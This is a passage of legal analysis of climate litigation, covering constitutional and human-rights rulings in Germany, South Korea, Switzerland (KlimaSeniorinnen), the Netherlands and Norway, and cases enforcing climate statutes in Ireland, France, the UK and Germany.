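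The court found the planned ordinance of 2025 inadequate because parliament had not set out the process for updating the targets in enough detail. Parliament also had to set the later emission amounts itself or give the government proper criteria for setting them. Approval of the government's ordinance by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, could not replace a law. But the judges did not require a complete path to 2050. They accepted that nobody could predict technology that far ahead and that fixing a path too early might hold back better options.

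The German court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to amend the act and left the existing targets in force. Parliament amended it within months. Unlike the Dutch courts, which may not order legislation, the German court can void a statute or require amendments, as the Ecologic Institute (2021) explains. The institute also stresses that the case considered only whether the act violated fundamental rights and did not assess German climate policy in general.

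### South Korea's nineteen years without a number

South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result on 29 August 2024. *Shifting the Mitigation Burden*, published by BIICL, a London institute for comparative law, calls it the first victory for plaintiffs in a government framework case in East Asia. Members of a youth group had filed the first of four complaints in March 2020. Later complainants included small children and one not yet born at the time of filing.

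The English version of the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case No. 2020HunMa389* (2024) is an unofficial translation by Plan 1.5, a climate organisation in Seoul. The organisation's director represented the young plaintiffs, according to Phillips's *South Korean Constitutional Court Ruling* (2024).

South Korea's 2021 climate law set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 and required the country to cut emissions by at least 35 percent from 2018 levels by 2030. The government raised the 2030 figure to 40 percent by decree. It then had to review its targets every five years and make each new target stricter than the last.

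The South Korean constitution gives citizens a right to "a healthy and pleasant environment", so the complainants could connect climate change to a right without an argument about future freedom. The court asked whether the state had taken at least the minimum appropriate and effective measures. For climate targets, it divided this into three questions: whether the target matches the country's share of the global effort, whether it shifts excessive burdens to the future, and whether the legal framework can effectively deliver the cuts.

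On the first question, the complainants offered several carbon budgets. If the global budget were divided by population, South Korea would use up its share around 2025 for a 1.5°C limit and around 2028 for 1.7°C. If it were divided by current emissions, those dates would be around 2032 and 2042. The judges found no "indisputable international consensus" on which method to apply to South Korea, and no domestic institution's calculation was accepted widely enough for a court to rely on. They therefore declined to say what the minimum emissions cut for 2030 should be.

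They also compared the target with a straight line from 2018 emissions to zero in 2050. By 2030, 12 of those 32 years would have passed, so the line implies a cut of 37.5 percent, slightly less than the government's 40 percent. The complainants objected that a straight line has no legal significance. The court upheld the target, partly because the government had also considered what each sector could achieve, but added that this did not mean the target was the best the country could do.

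The statute contained no figures, however, for the years from 2031 to 2049. The government pointed to the five-year reviews, but the Constitutional Court of Korea answered that a duty to improve each target does not determine by how much, so a government under pressure from industry could make a series of tiny improvements. The statute also did not require targets to be set ten years ahead, a practice the Paris process only encourages. And because each target applied to a single year, the reviews did not require the government to consider total emissions over the whole period.

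South Korea's record supported this concern. In 2016 the government replaced its target for 2020 with one for 2030 that was no stricter, and emissions kept rising until 2018. It also raised the total number of permits for 2017 in its emissions trading scheme. The complainants challenged the abandonment of the 2020 target directly, but the court refused to review a target that was no longer in force. As with the old Dutch 30 percent target, the abandoned promise was not enforceable, but its history was useful as evidence.

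The judges found a second violation in the way parliament had delegated the decision. Climate targets restrict people's economic freedom for decades, so the legislature itself must set at least their rough level. The court thought this duty was stronger because the people who will bear most of the burden cannot vote, a point a 12-year-old complainant had made at the hearing.

The South Korean judges gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to fix the provision and kept it in force in the meantime, because striking it down would also have abolished the 2030 target. Parliament could choose the intervals between targets, set minimum cuts while leaving the exact figures to the government, or limit total emissions over several years. In late April 2026, International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* still listed the case as in progress. The South Korean court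 was stricter than the German one about the length of the plan, because it required at least rough figures for the whole period up to 2049.

### A complete plan can still be a weak one

A consistency test works well for finding gaps in a law's targets. The South Korean statute plainly contains no targets between 2030 and 2050, and a judge can object to this without calculating the country's fair share. The test can also reveal postponement, as in Germany, where the early rules used up so much of the budget that the later ones would have to be drastic.

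This test is much less effective against a government that sets unambitious targets for every year. Suppose South Korea meets its 2030 target of about 437 million tonnes and then cuts emissions in a straight line to zero in 2050. It would emit about 4.4 billion tonnes over those twenty years. If it cut emissions only to 300 million tonnes by 2040 and made the remaining cuts in the 2040s, it would emit about 5.2 billion tonnes, almost a fifth more. Both plans cover every year and reach zero in 2050, so a court could strike down the slower one only by deciding how much delay is excessive.

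The South Korean judges showed how reluctant they would be to do that. The complainants also challenged the government's detailed plan for 2023 to 2030, in which the cuts in the last three years were about three times those in the first five. The judges agreed that early cuts would be ideal but said that some sectors need time to develop and adopt new technology. The plan also compared total emissions in 2018 with net emissions in 2030, after subtracting what forests absorb and industry captures, which makes the 40 percent cut look larger than it would on a like-for-like basis. The court dismissed the whole challenge to the plan.

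The German judgment requires slightly more on this point, since the targets after 2030 must lead to neutrality within the remaining carbon budget. But a court enforcing that requirement would again have to rely on a budget it considers too uncertain to serve as a cap, so only targets that overshot the budget by a large amount would clearly fail.

The test also works only if the state has adopted a demanding long-term goal. Without one, a weak near-term policy would pass. The German judges partly guarded against this by saying that a strategy that did not aim for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable.

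Another criticism is that the German court's reasoning treats climate policy, rather than climate change, as the main threat to freedom. The court rejected the complainants' argument about possible harm from heat and floods but accepted their argument about possible harm from future climate laws. This result is particularly odd for the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, who are more exposed to warming than most Germans but could not use the successful argument because German restrictions will never apply to them.

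In its defence, the German court's argument shows those who oppose climate laws in the name of liberty that delay also restricts liberty. It also let the judges apply the stricter review they reserve for state interference. But it depends on later governments obeying Article 20a and imposing the necessary restrictions. If they do not, the feared loss of freedom may never happen, and people will instead suffer from the warming, a harm to which the court applied only its lenient review. The South Korean reasoning mostly avoids this problem, because the burdens that parliament may not shift to the future include both the effects of climate change and the restrictions needed to limit it.

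## KlimaSeniorinnen: the procedural duties set by the European Court of Human Rights

On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights objected to a six-year gap in Swiss climate law, less than five months before the South Korean judges objected to nineteen years without a target. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, this was the first time an international court ruled on human rights grounds that a state was doing too little about climate change. The judges also listed what they would look for in a national climate policy, and any of the 46 states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights may be judged against that list.

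The main applicant was Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 women in Switzerland whose average age is 73. Four older women applied alongside it, and when one died, her son continued her case. The applicants argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to worse heatwaves, which are particularly dangerous for older women.

No Swiss authority had examined the substance of this complaint. The environment ministry rejected it for lack of standing, and two courts agreed. The Federal Supreme Court reasoned that warming would not reach the critical limit for some time, so the women were not yet affected intensely enough to sue.

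The Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the European Court of Human Rights' most important cases, held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8 by failing to put an adequate climate policy in place. It held unanimously that Switzerland had also violated Article 6, because Swiss courts had never properly considered the association's claim. It saw no need to decide whether the right to life under Article 2 applied as well. The association won on both articles, but the court declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible.

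### Why the association could sue and the women could not

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest. An individual applicant must be a "victim", which usually means someone directly affected by the disputed act or omission. Because climate change affects everyone to some degree, a loose reading of this rule would let the whole population sue, while a strict reading might let nobody sue.

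The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this by setting a stricter test for individuals than for associations. An individual must show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The judges called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it, although all belonged to a vulnerable group. Three had supplied medical records and described how they suffered in hot weather. The court accepted that heatwaves reduced their quality of life, but found no critical condition that ordinary precautions and the measures available in Switzerland could not relieve. The fourth had a certificate for asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

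An association can sue if it meets three conditions:

- It is lawfully established in the country or has standing to act there.
- Its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in the country.
- It is genuinely qualified to represent people who face specific climate threats to their lives, health or well-being.

An association does not have to show that any of the people it represents could have sued alone. The judges reasoned that climate cases are too complex and expensive for most individuals, and that associations can represent people who have little say in today's decisions. They drew partly on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental matters that nearly every European state has ratified, but did not go as far as its very broad standing rules.

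Oddly, the association won a case about its members' rights although the court had not found that any member was a victim. Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter, called this "the worst of both worlds". Under Article 34 of the Convention, a non-governmental organisation must itself claim to be a victim, and he thought the majority had created the public-interest lawsuit it said it wanted to avoid. He would have considered an exception if the court had accepted that no individual could ever meet the test for being a victim. But the majority had said only that these four women lacked sufficient evidence, which implies that somebody else might succeed. The majority answered that the association acts as a representative, and that the conditions for standing exclude groups with no real link to the people affected. Those conditions limit who can sue, but this answer does not really explain how a representative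 can win on behalf of people who may have no case of their own.

The right to a hearing under Article 6 covers commitments that a state has already put into domestic law, but it does not help a claimant who wants the state to adopt new ones. Article 6 gives nobody a right to have a court review or rewrite a statute, so the Swiss courts did not have to hear the association's demand for stricter legislation. But the association had also complained that the authorities were failing to carry out Switzerland's existing climate law, and it was entitled to a proper hearing on that complaint.

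### Discretion over the aim and over the means

The Grand Chamber held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change. The court's earlier environmental cases had concerned a specific source of pollution, such as a steelworks, and people who lived near it. Climate change has no single source, and its damage reaches people through a long chain of causes. The court therefore held it was enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", and the association did not have to prove that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had acted. This test also defeated the "drop in the ocean" defence, which the Swiss government had raised in much the same form as the Dutch government.

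In environmental cases the court normally gives states a wide margin of appreciation, meaning discretion over how they meet their obligations. In KlimaSeniorinnen it kept that margin wide for the means but narrowed it for the aims, because the threat is so serious and states have themselves committed to becoming carbon neutral. A government may choose between a carbon tax and a ban on oil heating, for example, but it must have an effective target.

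The judges treated the states' own climate pledges as one reason to supervise those states more closely. They cited *Demir and Baykara*, the judgment behind the common ground method that the Dutch Supreme Court had used in *Urgenda*.

But the Grand Chamber drew a more modest conclusion from that common ground than the Dutch justices did. It held that the Paris Agreement's temperature limit cannot by itself show whether a country is doing enough, because each state has to define its own path to carbon neutrality. The Convention requires every state to reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with the aim of reaching net neutrality within about three decades.

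### The five items in paragraph 550

Paragraph 550 of the judgment lists five things the authorities need to do. The court examines whether they have had "due regard" to that need, and it judges the record as a whole, so a single failing does not necessarily amount to a violation. A summary of what Swiss law required on 14 February 2024, the judges' cut-off date for the facts, shows most of the Swiss failings.

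| Period | Cut in emissions from 1990 levels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 20% by 2020 | In force, but missed |
| 2021–2024 | A further 1.5 percentage points a year | In force |
| 2025–2030 | None | No legislation |
| 2031–2040 | At least 64% on average, reaching 75% in 2040 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| 2041–2050 | At least 89% on average, reaching net zero in 2050 | Enacted, not yet in force |

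A state must set a date for carbon neutrality and specify how much it will emit until then, using a carbon budget "or another equivalent method of quantification". Switzerland had set a date, in an act not yet in force, but had no budget. The government replied that no established method existed for calculating a national budget, and that its climate policy and its pledge under the Paris Agreement served a similar purpose. The European Court of Human Rights doubted that any climate framework could be effective without quantified limits on national emissions, and said that a pledge could hardly make up for their absence. It found support in the *Neubauer* order, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had also refused to accept uncertainty as a reason for having no figure.

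**Interim targets and pathways.** States may divide interim targets by sector or in some other way, but the targets and pathways must be capable in principle of meeting the overall goal. The Swiss gap from 2025 to 2030 originated in a June 2021 referendum, when voters rejected a climate law. The law grew out of a 2017 government proposal for a 50 percent cut by 2030, with 30 percentage points made at home and the rest abroad. After the vote, Parliament passed a stopgap that ran only to 2024, and the later Climate Act set interim targets only from 2031.

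In December 2021, Switzerland filed an international pledge to cut its emissions by at least 50 percent by 2030. The pledge included years that its own law did not cover. Under the Paris Agreement, this gap is a weakness in how the state carries out its pledge. It is more serious under Article 8, because the court requires a binding national framework with targets and timelines. The Climate Act did oblige the government to propose concrete measures "in good time", but the judges did not accept a promise of future measures as effective protection.

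**Evidence of compliance.** The state must be able to show that it is meeting its targets or is on track to meet them. Switzerland had aimed to cut emissions by 20 percent by 2020 but achieved an average cut of about 11 percent between 2013 and 2020, and the government admitted that it had missed the target. As in the Dutch case, an old official document counted against the government. In 2009 it had cited the same range of 25 to 40 percent for industrialised countries and reported that a path based on 20 percent would not be enough in the long term.

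**Regular updating.** States must keep their targets up to date with the best available evidence. The court made no separate finding against Switzerland on this duty, although the government had relied on a 2012 policy paper to defend its lack of a carbon budget.

**Timely and consistent action.** This duty covers both making laws and carrying them out. The court repeated the duty's wording in its final verdict, finding that Switzerland had failed to act "in good time and in an appropriate and consistent manner".

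In addition to the listed duties, states must take measures to adapt to the most severe effects of climate change. They must also publish the important information behind their policies and have procedures for taking the views of affected people into account. The court did not examine Swiss adaptation measures because the failings on emissions were enough to decide the case.

### Why the judgment contains no figure for Switzerland

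The association wanted the European Court of Human Rights to say that Switzerland must bring its annual emissions into line with a cut of at least 40 percent by 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2050, though it did not ask the court to prescribe particular policies. The court declined. Its judgments are essentially declaratory, meaning they establish a violation and normally let the state choose how to end it. The judges said they could not be "detailed or prescriptive" given the complexity of climate policy and the state's wide discretion over means. They awarded the association €80,000 in costs and left supervision to the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives that was still dealing with Swiss resistance to the judgment in April 2026.

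States' reduced margin of appreciation over their climate aims might have allowed the court to set a percentage for emissions cuts. But the court would have needed a rule for dividing the global effort among states, and it had just said that each state defines its own path. The Dutch courts in *Urgenda* could use a range that governments had endorsed for 2020, but the Grand Chamber did not identify a similar range for 2030.

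### How procedural is a duty to quantify?

If the first item on the list were a purely procedural duty, the Swiss government could add up the emissions its existing targets allow, publish the total as a budget and change nothing else. Switzerland pledged in 2021 to cut emissions by an average of at least 35 percent from 2021 to 2030, so emissions in that decade could equal 6.5 years of emissions at the 1990 level. The Climate Act would allow another 3.6 years' worth in the 2030s and 1.1 in the 2040s, for a total of a little over eleven years. This total is approximate because Switzerland planned to make some of the 2021–2030 cuts abroad.

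However, the judgment requires the quantity to be in line with the overall national or global goal, so the government must explain how the two are related. If the goal is a global temperature limit, the government has to say what share of the remaining global carbon budget it is claiming, and why. A judge who will not choose a sharing rule can still ask the government to state its own and then check whether its policy follows that rule. The association had already used an equal share per person to argue that Swiss plans allowed too many emissions.

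The duties also place some limits on substance. A state that planned to reach neutrality in 2080 would fail however carefully it quantified its emissions, and so would one whose interim targets could not lead to its own goal. Within those limits, the government still has a lot of discretion. It can choose a sharing rule that suits it, and paragraph 550 does not specify which rules are unacceptable.

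Bähr (2025), the association's lead lawyer, reads the judgment more strictly, arguing that a state must base its climate law on a national carbon budget and take account of the emissions caused by goods it imports. On the budget, her reading goes beyond the wording of paragraph 550, which accepts an equivalent method. The passages on Switzerland support her view of the budget better, because there the judges relied heavily on the absence of a budget and were unimpressed by the government's alternatives. It is still an open question whether detailed annual limits up to a country's neutrality date count as "equivalent".

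The duty is procedural in that the court does not set the carbon budget itself. Its practical effect is likely to be greater than that suggests, because a published budget gives the next claimant a figure to enforce, and a government will find its own figure harder to dispute than a calculation of its share made by someone else.

### Judge Eicke's dissent and the answers to it

Eicke accepted that climate change is urgent and voted with his colleagues on Article 6, but he objected to the majority's reading of Article 8. In his view, the majority had created a new right with no basis in the Convention and gone beyond the limits of interpretation.

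His best legal argument is that the omission was deliberate. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, has repeatedly recommended adding a right to a healthy environment to the Convention, and governments have never agreed. Under its case law, the court cannot use interpretation to create a right that the Convention left out, particularly if the omission was intentional. The majority replied that it was protecting people from harm, which Article 8 already covers in pollution cases, not protecting the environment for its own sake. It also said that it had no authority to enforce the Paris Agreement and was using the agreement only to interpret the Convention. This is a good answer on whether states have any duty at all. It is less convincing on the details of paragraph 550, because the connection between respect for private life and a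 carbon budget is remote.

Eicke also doubted that judges could assess climate policy. One official Swiss climate report ran to 297 dense pages, and a review of an earlier Swiss submission under the UN system had required 21 experts in six fields. The European Court has no comparable expertise, but the judges did not need it in the Swiss case. They declined to resolve the parties' dispute over studies criticising Swiss policy because Switzerland had left some years uncovered and had set no carbon budget, which was enough to decide the case. Eicke's criticism would matter much more if a state had a complete plan and claimants argued that its targets were out of date, since the court would then have to assess the "best available evidence" itself.

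He also warned the court not to appear to base a violation on the referendum, a democratic vote. But the Swiss government itself had explained that voters objected to the proposed means, not to cutting emissions, and in June 2023 voters approved the Climate Act. The majority added that a referendum does not excuse a state from its Convention duties. It argued more generally that short-term interests may prevail because the people who will live with the consequences cannot vote today, and that this gives courts an additional reason to check the outcome.

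Finally, Eicke feared that lawsuits would distract governments, slow down legislation and give people false hope. He pointed out that by the time a case reaches Strasbourg, the law in dispute has often changed. Something similar happened here. International IDEA's chronology shows that the Swiss parliament passed a revised CO₂ Act on 15 March 2024, a month after the judges had fixed the facts but before they delivered the judgment. Eicke offered no evidence that litigation slows climate policy in general, beyond his experience of how the court works.

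He would have preferred the court to stop at Article 6, or "at a push" to find a procedural violation of Article 8 concerning access to courts and information. That would have sent the dispute back to Swiss judges. Both sides therefore accepted that the Convention imposes procedural duties in this field, but they disagreed about whether those duties include setting a quantified path to neutrality.

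### Bonaire: the list applied to a country with a climate law

In its Bonaire judgment of 28 January 2026, the Hague District Court applied the list to a country that had already done some of what Switzerland had not. The Dutch Climate Act sets a goal of net zero emissions by 2050 and aims for a 55 percent cut from 1990 levels by 2030. Greenpeace Netherlands argued that these targets were far below the country's fair share. It wanted the state to reach net zero by 2040, or by 2030 if the Netherlands could count reductions it financed abroad, and to set a national carbon budget.

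De Jong and van Asselt (2026), in Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case*, explain how the Dutch judges used the Strasbourg judgment. Several of the Dutch court's main findings closely match paragraph 550 of that judgment. The court found that the Netherlands had no clear figure for its remaining emissions and no interim targets or pathways between 2030 and 2050, and that it would probably miss the goals it did have. The court also noted that a state has wide discretion over means, but must choose measures suitable for reaching the goal and carry them out.

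The list was much less helpful on whether the 55 percent goal was high enough, so the judges turned to international climate law, including the 2025 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. They relied on a decision from the climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, in which governments repeated the IPCC's figure of a 43 percent cut in global emissions by 2030. The Hague court treated this figure as a binding interim target for developed countries. De Jong and van Asselt criticise that step because the decision is not legally binding and the judges did not apply the International Court's reasoning about when such decisions can be binding. They also find weak support for the court's complaint that Dutch targets omit aviation and shipping.

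The judges found the government's reasons for its existing targets insufficient, but did not say what an adequate Dutch target would be. As in *Urgenda*, the state lost partly because it could not explain why its effort was fair. It had not justified why Dutch emissions per person should be well above the global average budget per person, or why the calculation should start from the country's past emissions, a method called grandfathering that gives large emitters a larger share of the remaining budget. The court also found "strong indications" that the Dutch targets were below the UN minimum for developed countries and held that the state had not shown otherwise.

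The Grand Chamber had left adaptation aside, but adaptation was central for the people of Bonaire. The Hague court found that the state had discriminated against them by failing to take sufficient and timely measures to protect the island.

Like the Strasbourg judgment, the order requires the state to set targets but leaves their level to the government. Within 18 months, by late July 2027, the state must adopt binding interim targets for the whole economy on the way to net zero. It must also quantify its remaining emissions and produce an adaptation plan. The court dismissed Greenpeace's request for specific reductions. It said that judges should be restrained when an order requires the state to draft rules that also affect people outside the case.

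The government's appeal does not automatically suspend the order, because the Hague judges declared it provisionally enforceable. If Greenpeace considers the government's new targets too low, another court can review the choices behind them in a dispute over compliance. But de Jong and van Asselt point out that this court could not impose a percentage either, because the claim for one has already failed. It might therefore reject a weak target and tell the government to set another, without being able to say exactly what would be enough. The *Urgenda* order was more intrusive, but anyone could check whether emissions had fallen by 25 percent.

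### Norway: an assessment that could wait

In October 2025 the European Court considered a complaint by Greenpeace Nordic and other applicants that Norway had licensed oil and gas exploration on its continental shelf in 2016 without properly assessing the effects on the climate. The case concerned a particular licensing decision, whereas the Swiss and Bonaire cases concerned national climate policy as a whole.

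The judges extended the procedural side of Article 8 to such decisions. Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), a state must assess the environmental effects honestly, thoroughly and in good time, using the best scientific evidence it can get. The court nevertheless unanimously found no violation, and it also rejected the applicants' claims about discrimination, climate anxiety, Indigenous rights and access to an effective remedy (Heri and Jamali, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, 2025).

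Norway won because it could still make a comprehensive assessment after exploration but before extraction, when a company sought permission for a particular project. According to the headnote of the European Court of Human Rights' *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), delaying the assessment in this way was not "inherently insufficient", and there was no sign of a structural problem. People affected by the climate risks of oil production could also effectively challenge a project's authorisation.

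This is in slight tension with the Swiss judgment, in which a promise to propose measures "in good time" was not enough. The best way to reconcile the two is to compare what happened during each delay. Switzerland kept emitting greenhouse gases with no rules for the coming years. In Norway, companies with exploration licences needed a further decision before they could produce any oil, and opponents could challenge that decision in court. The weakness of the Norwegian approach is that an exploration licence creates expectations and investment, which may make it harder for a government to refuse permission once a company has found oil.

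## Holding governments to targets in their own climate laws

The Strasbourg judges had to derive a duty to plan from the right to respect for private life. In some countries, parliament has put such a duty into a climate act, which gives claimants a much simpler case. They can argue that the government's plan does not do what the act requires, without relying on human rights. The act sets the standard, so the court does not have to work out the country's fair share of emissions cuts or defend a number of its own. Claimants have won such cases in Ireland, France, the United Kingdom and Germany.

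### Ireland: a plan that was too vague

Ireland's climate act of 2015 set the objective of a "low carbon, climate resilient and environmentally sustainable economy" by the end of 2050, but did not specify a percentage cut in emissions. Section 4 required the government, at least every five years, to adopt a plan that would "specify the manner in which it is proposed to achieve" that objective. Under the first plan, adopted in 2017, emissions would rise in the early years. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, challenged the plan, lost in the High Court and appealed directly to the Supreme Court.

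In *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v. The Government of Ireland* (2020), the government argued that its climate plan was policy, so judges could check the procedure, such as whether ministers had consulted the public, but not the content. Chief Justice Clarke replied for a unanimous court that a policy becomes law once parliament enacts it. He said that how much farmers or drivers should contribute may still be a political choice, but whether the plan does what the statute requires is a legal question. He left open how courts should treat such a plan if no statute required it.

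Clarke decided how much detail the act required by looking at its purpose. Parliament had wanted the public to know how the government meant to reach the objective, so a plan had to tell a "reasonable and interested" person enough to judge whether it was realistic. It also had to cover all 33 years to 2050, although it could give less detail for the later years. The 2017 plan fell well short. It said that detailed measures for the whole period were neither prudent nor possible, and its farming chapter proposed further research into subjects such as beef genomics. The judges also gave weight to the expert council set up under the same act, which had reported that emissions were growing by 2 million tonnes a year when they should have been falling by 1 million.

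On 31 July 2020 the court quashed the 2017 plan. The government had published a more detailed plan in 2019, but that plan could not repair the defect because the government had not put it through the public consultation the act required. The University of Victoria's *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v. The Government of Ireland* notes that the group's human rights arguments did not contribute to this result, because the court held that the group had no standing to raise them.

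The judgment did not require the next plan to be more ambitious. A detailed plan for slow cuts might have satisfied the court, and Clarke said people who disliked such a plan could vote for another government. In 2021 Ireland's parliament went further than the court had asked and rewrote the act to include a goal of climate neutrality by 2050, five-year carbon budgets and annual action plans. The first two budgets had to be consistent with a 51 percent cut in emissions between 2018 and 2030, so future claimants would have specific figures to rely on.

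### France: off its own trajectory

The French Energy Code already set a target of cutting emissions by 40 percent between 1990 and 2030, and the government issued decrees with carbon budgets for successive periods. In 2018 Grande-Synthe, a low-lying town near Dunkirk, asked the government to do more and received no answer, which French law treats as a refusal. The town challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

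In November 2020 the Conseil d'État accepted that the town's exposure to flooding gave it standing. The judges used the Paris Agreement to interpret the French target but would not apply the agreement directly. They noted that France had exceeded its first carbon budget and that the government had then raised the second, which moved part of the effort to later years. They gave the government three months to show that it could still meet the 40 percent target.

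The government failed to persuade the Conseil d'État, which annulled the refusal on 1 July 2021. The court noted that the official path called for emissions cuts of about 6 percent in 2019–2023 and 12 percent in 2024–2028. It gave little weight to the sharp fall in emissions in 2020, because the pandemic had caused much of it. It ordered the prime minister to take "all useful measures" by 31 March 2022 to get back on the path to the 2030 target. The government pointed to a new climate law and additional spending. In May 2023 the court found that these still did not make it credible enough that the target would be met. It set a new deadline of 30 June 2024 but declined to impose a financial penalty.

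The other French case, the Affaire du Siècle ("case of the century"), concerned past emissions. Four associations asked the Paris Administrative Court to hold the state liable for ecological damage, which the French Civil Code recognises as harm to nature itself. In February 2021 the court held the state responsible to the extent that it had exceeded its carbon budget for 2015–2018. The excess was 62 million tonnes. In October 2021 the court considered that low emissions in 2020 had made up for most of the excess, and it ordered the government to compensate for the remaining 15 million tonnes by the end of 2022.

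When the associations returned to ask for a penalty of €1.1 billion, the court refused, holding in December 2023 that the state had repaired the damage, though late. This is the only case from the four countries in which judges measured compliance in tonnes already emitted. A tonne avoided because of a lockdown counted as much as one avoided by insulating a house, so although the order was formally met, it is hard to know how much of the reduction the government produced.

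### The United Kingdom: what the minister knew

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the British government to set legally binding five-year carbon budgets on the way to a 2050 target, which has been net zero since 2019. Under section 13, the minister must prepare policies that he or she "considers will enable" the budgets to be met, and section 14 requires a report to Parliament explaining them. Because the test depends on the minister's own judgment, a claimant who simply thinks the policies are too weak will struggle. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project, the claimants in the two British cases, argued that the minister had lacked the information needed to form a lawful judgment.

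The first case concerned the Net Zero Strategy of October 2021. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. But they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, or how the government would make up the missing 5 percent. In July 2022 the High Court held that without this information the minister could not properly assess whether the plan would work. Parliament had not received it either, so the report also breached section 14. The judge rejected the claimants' human rights argument and their argument that the quantified policies must deliver 100 percent of the cuts. He ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

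The government met the deadline with the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, which listed the expected savings from each policy. The same three organisations sued again. In May 2024 the High Court found that the minister had accepted that every policy would deliver its savings in full, although the official papers did not support this assumption. It also found that the papers had not given him clear enough information about which policies were at risk. Quantified savings were still slightly below what the sixth budget needed, so the plan had almost no margin if any policy fell short.

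A new government took office that July and did not defend the plan on appeal. It published a replacement in October 2025, after the court's deadline was extended. The two successful lawsuits thus led to two new plans, and the judgments require officials to tell the minister more about what each policy is likely to deliver. A minister who has to read that a policy will probably fail may look for a better one. But both judgments concerned the quality of a decision, and a minister with good information could lawfully have been more optimistic than the claimants liked.

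### Germany: a programme 200 million tonnes short

The German statute is stricter on this point because it does not say that the government need only believe its measures will work. Section 3 of the Federal Climate Protection Act, as amended after the *Neubauer* order, says that emissions "are" reduced by at least 65 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Section 9 requires the government to adopt a programme of measures to reach the target.

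Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, has repeatedly sued under the act. In November 2023 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the government to adopt emergency programmes for transport and buildings, which had exceeded their annual limits. On 16 May 2024 the same court ordered the government to add to its general programme of 2023. It also upheld a separate suit on the target for natural sinks, such as forests, according to Klinger (2025), the association's lawyer, in *Klimaschutzprogramme*.

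Two months later an amended act came into force. The measures had previously had to keep each sector within its own annual limits, but now the government has to take further action only if total emissions across all sectors are too high in two successive years. The part of the May judgment that dealt with sectors had lost its legal basis, and both sides agreed to end that part of the case. The 2030 target was still in the act, so the dispute over it continued.

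On 29 January 2026, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, settled that dispute in the association's favour in *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026). The government had argued that the act gives nobody enforceable rights. The judges answered that this rule applies to individuals and companies, but that recognised environmental associations may sue over breaches of environmental law without claiming any right of their own. They added that the national targets serve European Union law, which guarantees associations access to a court.

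The Bundesverwaltungsgericht found that the programme fell short by the government's own forecasts, which put its savings at 900 million tonnes when the target required 1,100 million. The government suggested that the federal states, companies, citizens or other EU countries might supply further cuts. The court held that the government could not rely on these in choosing its measures, and could take them into account only as far as the official projections included them. The programme itself had to contain every measure needed to reach the target. The government could decide which measures to use, and could replace old ones with new ones or update its forecasts.

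Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung muss beim Klimaschutz nachschärfen* (2026) reported on the day of the judgment that the environment ministry's state secretary had promised a new programme by March that would "heal" all the defects of the old one. The government adopted the new programme on 25 March 2026. In early May, Deutsche Umwelthilfe went back to the Berlin-Brandenburg court, where it applied to enforce the January judgment and filed a new suit against the 2026 programme.

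The dispute over the 2030 target is now largely about which forecast to use. In January, Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2026) cited an official projection that Germany would miss the target by 25 million tonnes in that year. The government says its new programme will save 27.1 million tonnes, which would be enough. But eleven days before the cabinet adopted the programme, the Federal Environment Agency published new projections. These show a cut of only 62.6 percent by 2030, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DUH v. Federal Republic of Germany*. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Neue Klimaklagen gegen die Bundesregierung* (2026) puts the resulting gap at about 30 million tonnes. On those figures, the programme would fall short by around 3 million tonnes, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

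The association's reading fits the text better, because the act tells the government to take account of the current projections. The government can fairly reply that it could not rebuild a whole programme in eleven days, but it could have postponed the decision, since missing the March deadline would have carried no sanction.

The other complaints are harder for a court to assess. The association argues that several measures, including converting gas power plants to green hydrogen, lack a legal basis, realistic funding or technical feasibility. It also says that the government sent the draft to its Expert Council on Climate Issues in four instalments, with late changes affecting about 70 percent of the expected savings. The gap is much wider after 2030. The new projections show a cut of about 80 percent by 2040, but the act requires 88 percent. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law lists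 the suit as pending.

German states have climate laws too, and on 3 December 2026 the Higher Administrative Court in Mannheim ordered Baden-Württemberg to do more to meet its own targets. The state's law requires extra measures if scientists forecast a significant shortfall. Scientists forecast a shortfall in 2024, but the governing Greens and Christian Democrats could not agree on whether it was significant and took no decision. The judges ruled that the shortfall was significant. The state government said only that it was waiting for the written reasons, according to WNOZ's *Landesregierung reagiert verhalten auf Gerichtsschlappe* (2026).

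### An adequate plan and an achieved cut

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht described the German government's duty as an obligation of result, but the required result is a programme whose forecast savings add up to the target. Emissions may still be higher than forecast. A recession or a mild winter may also lower them even if the programme is poor, much as the pandemic helped the French state by lowering emissions.

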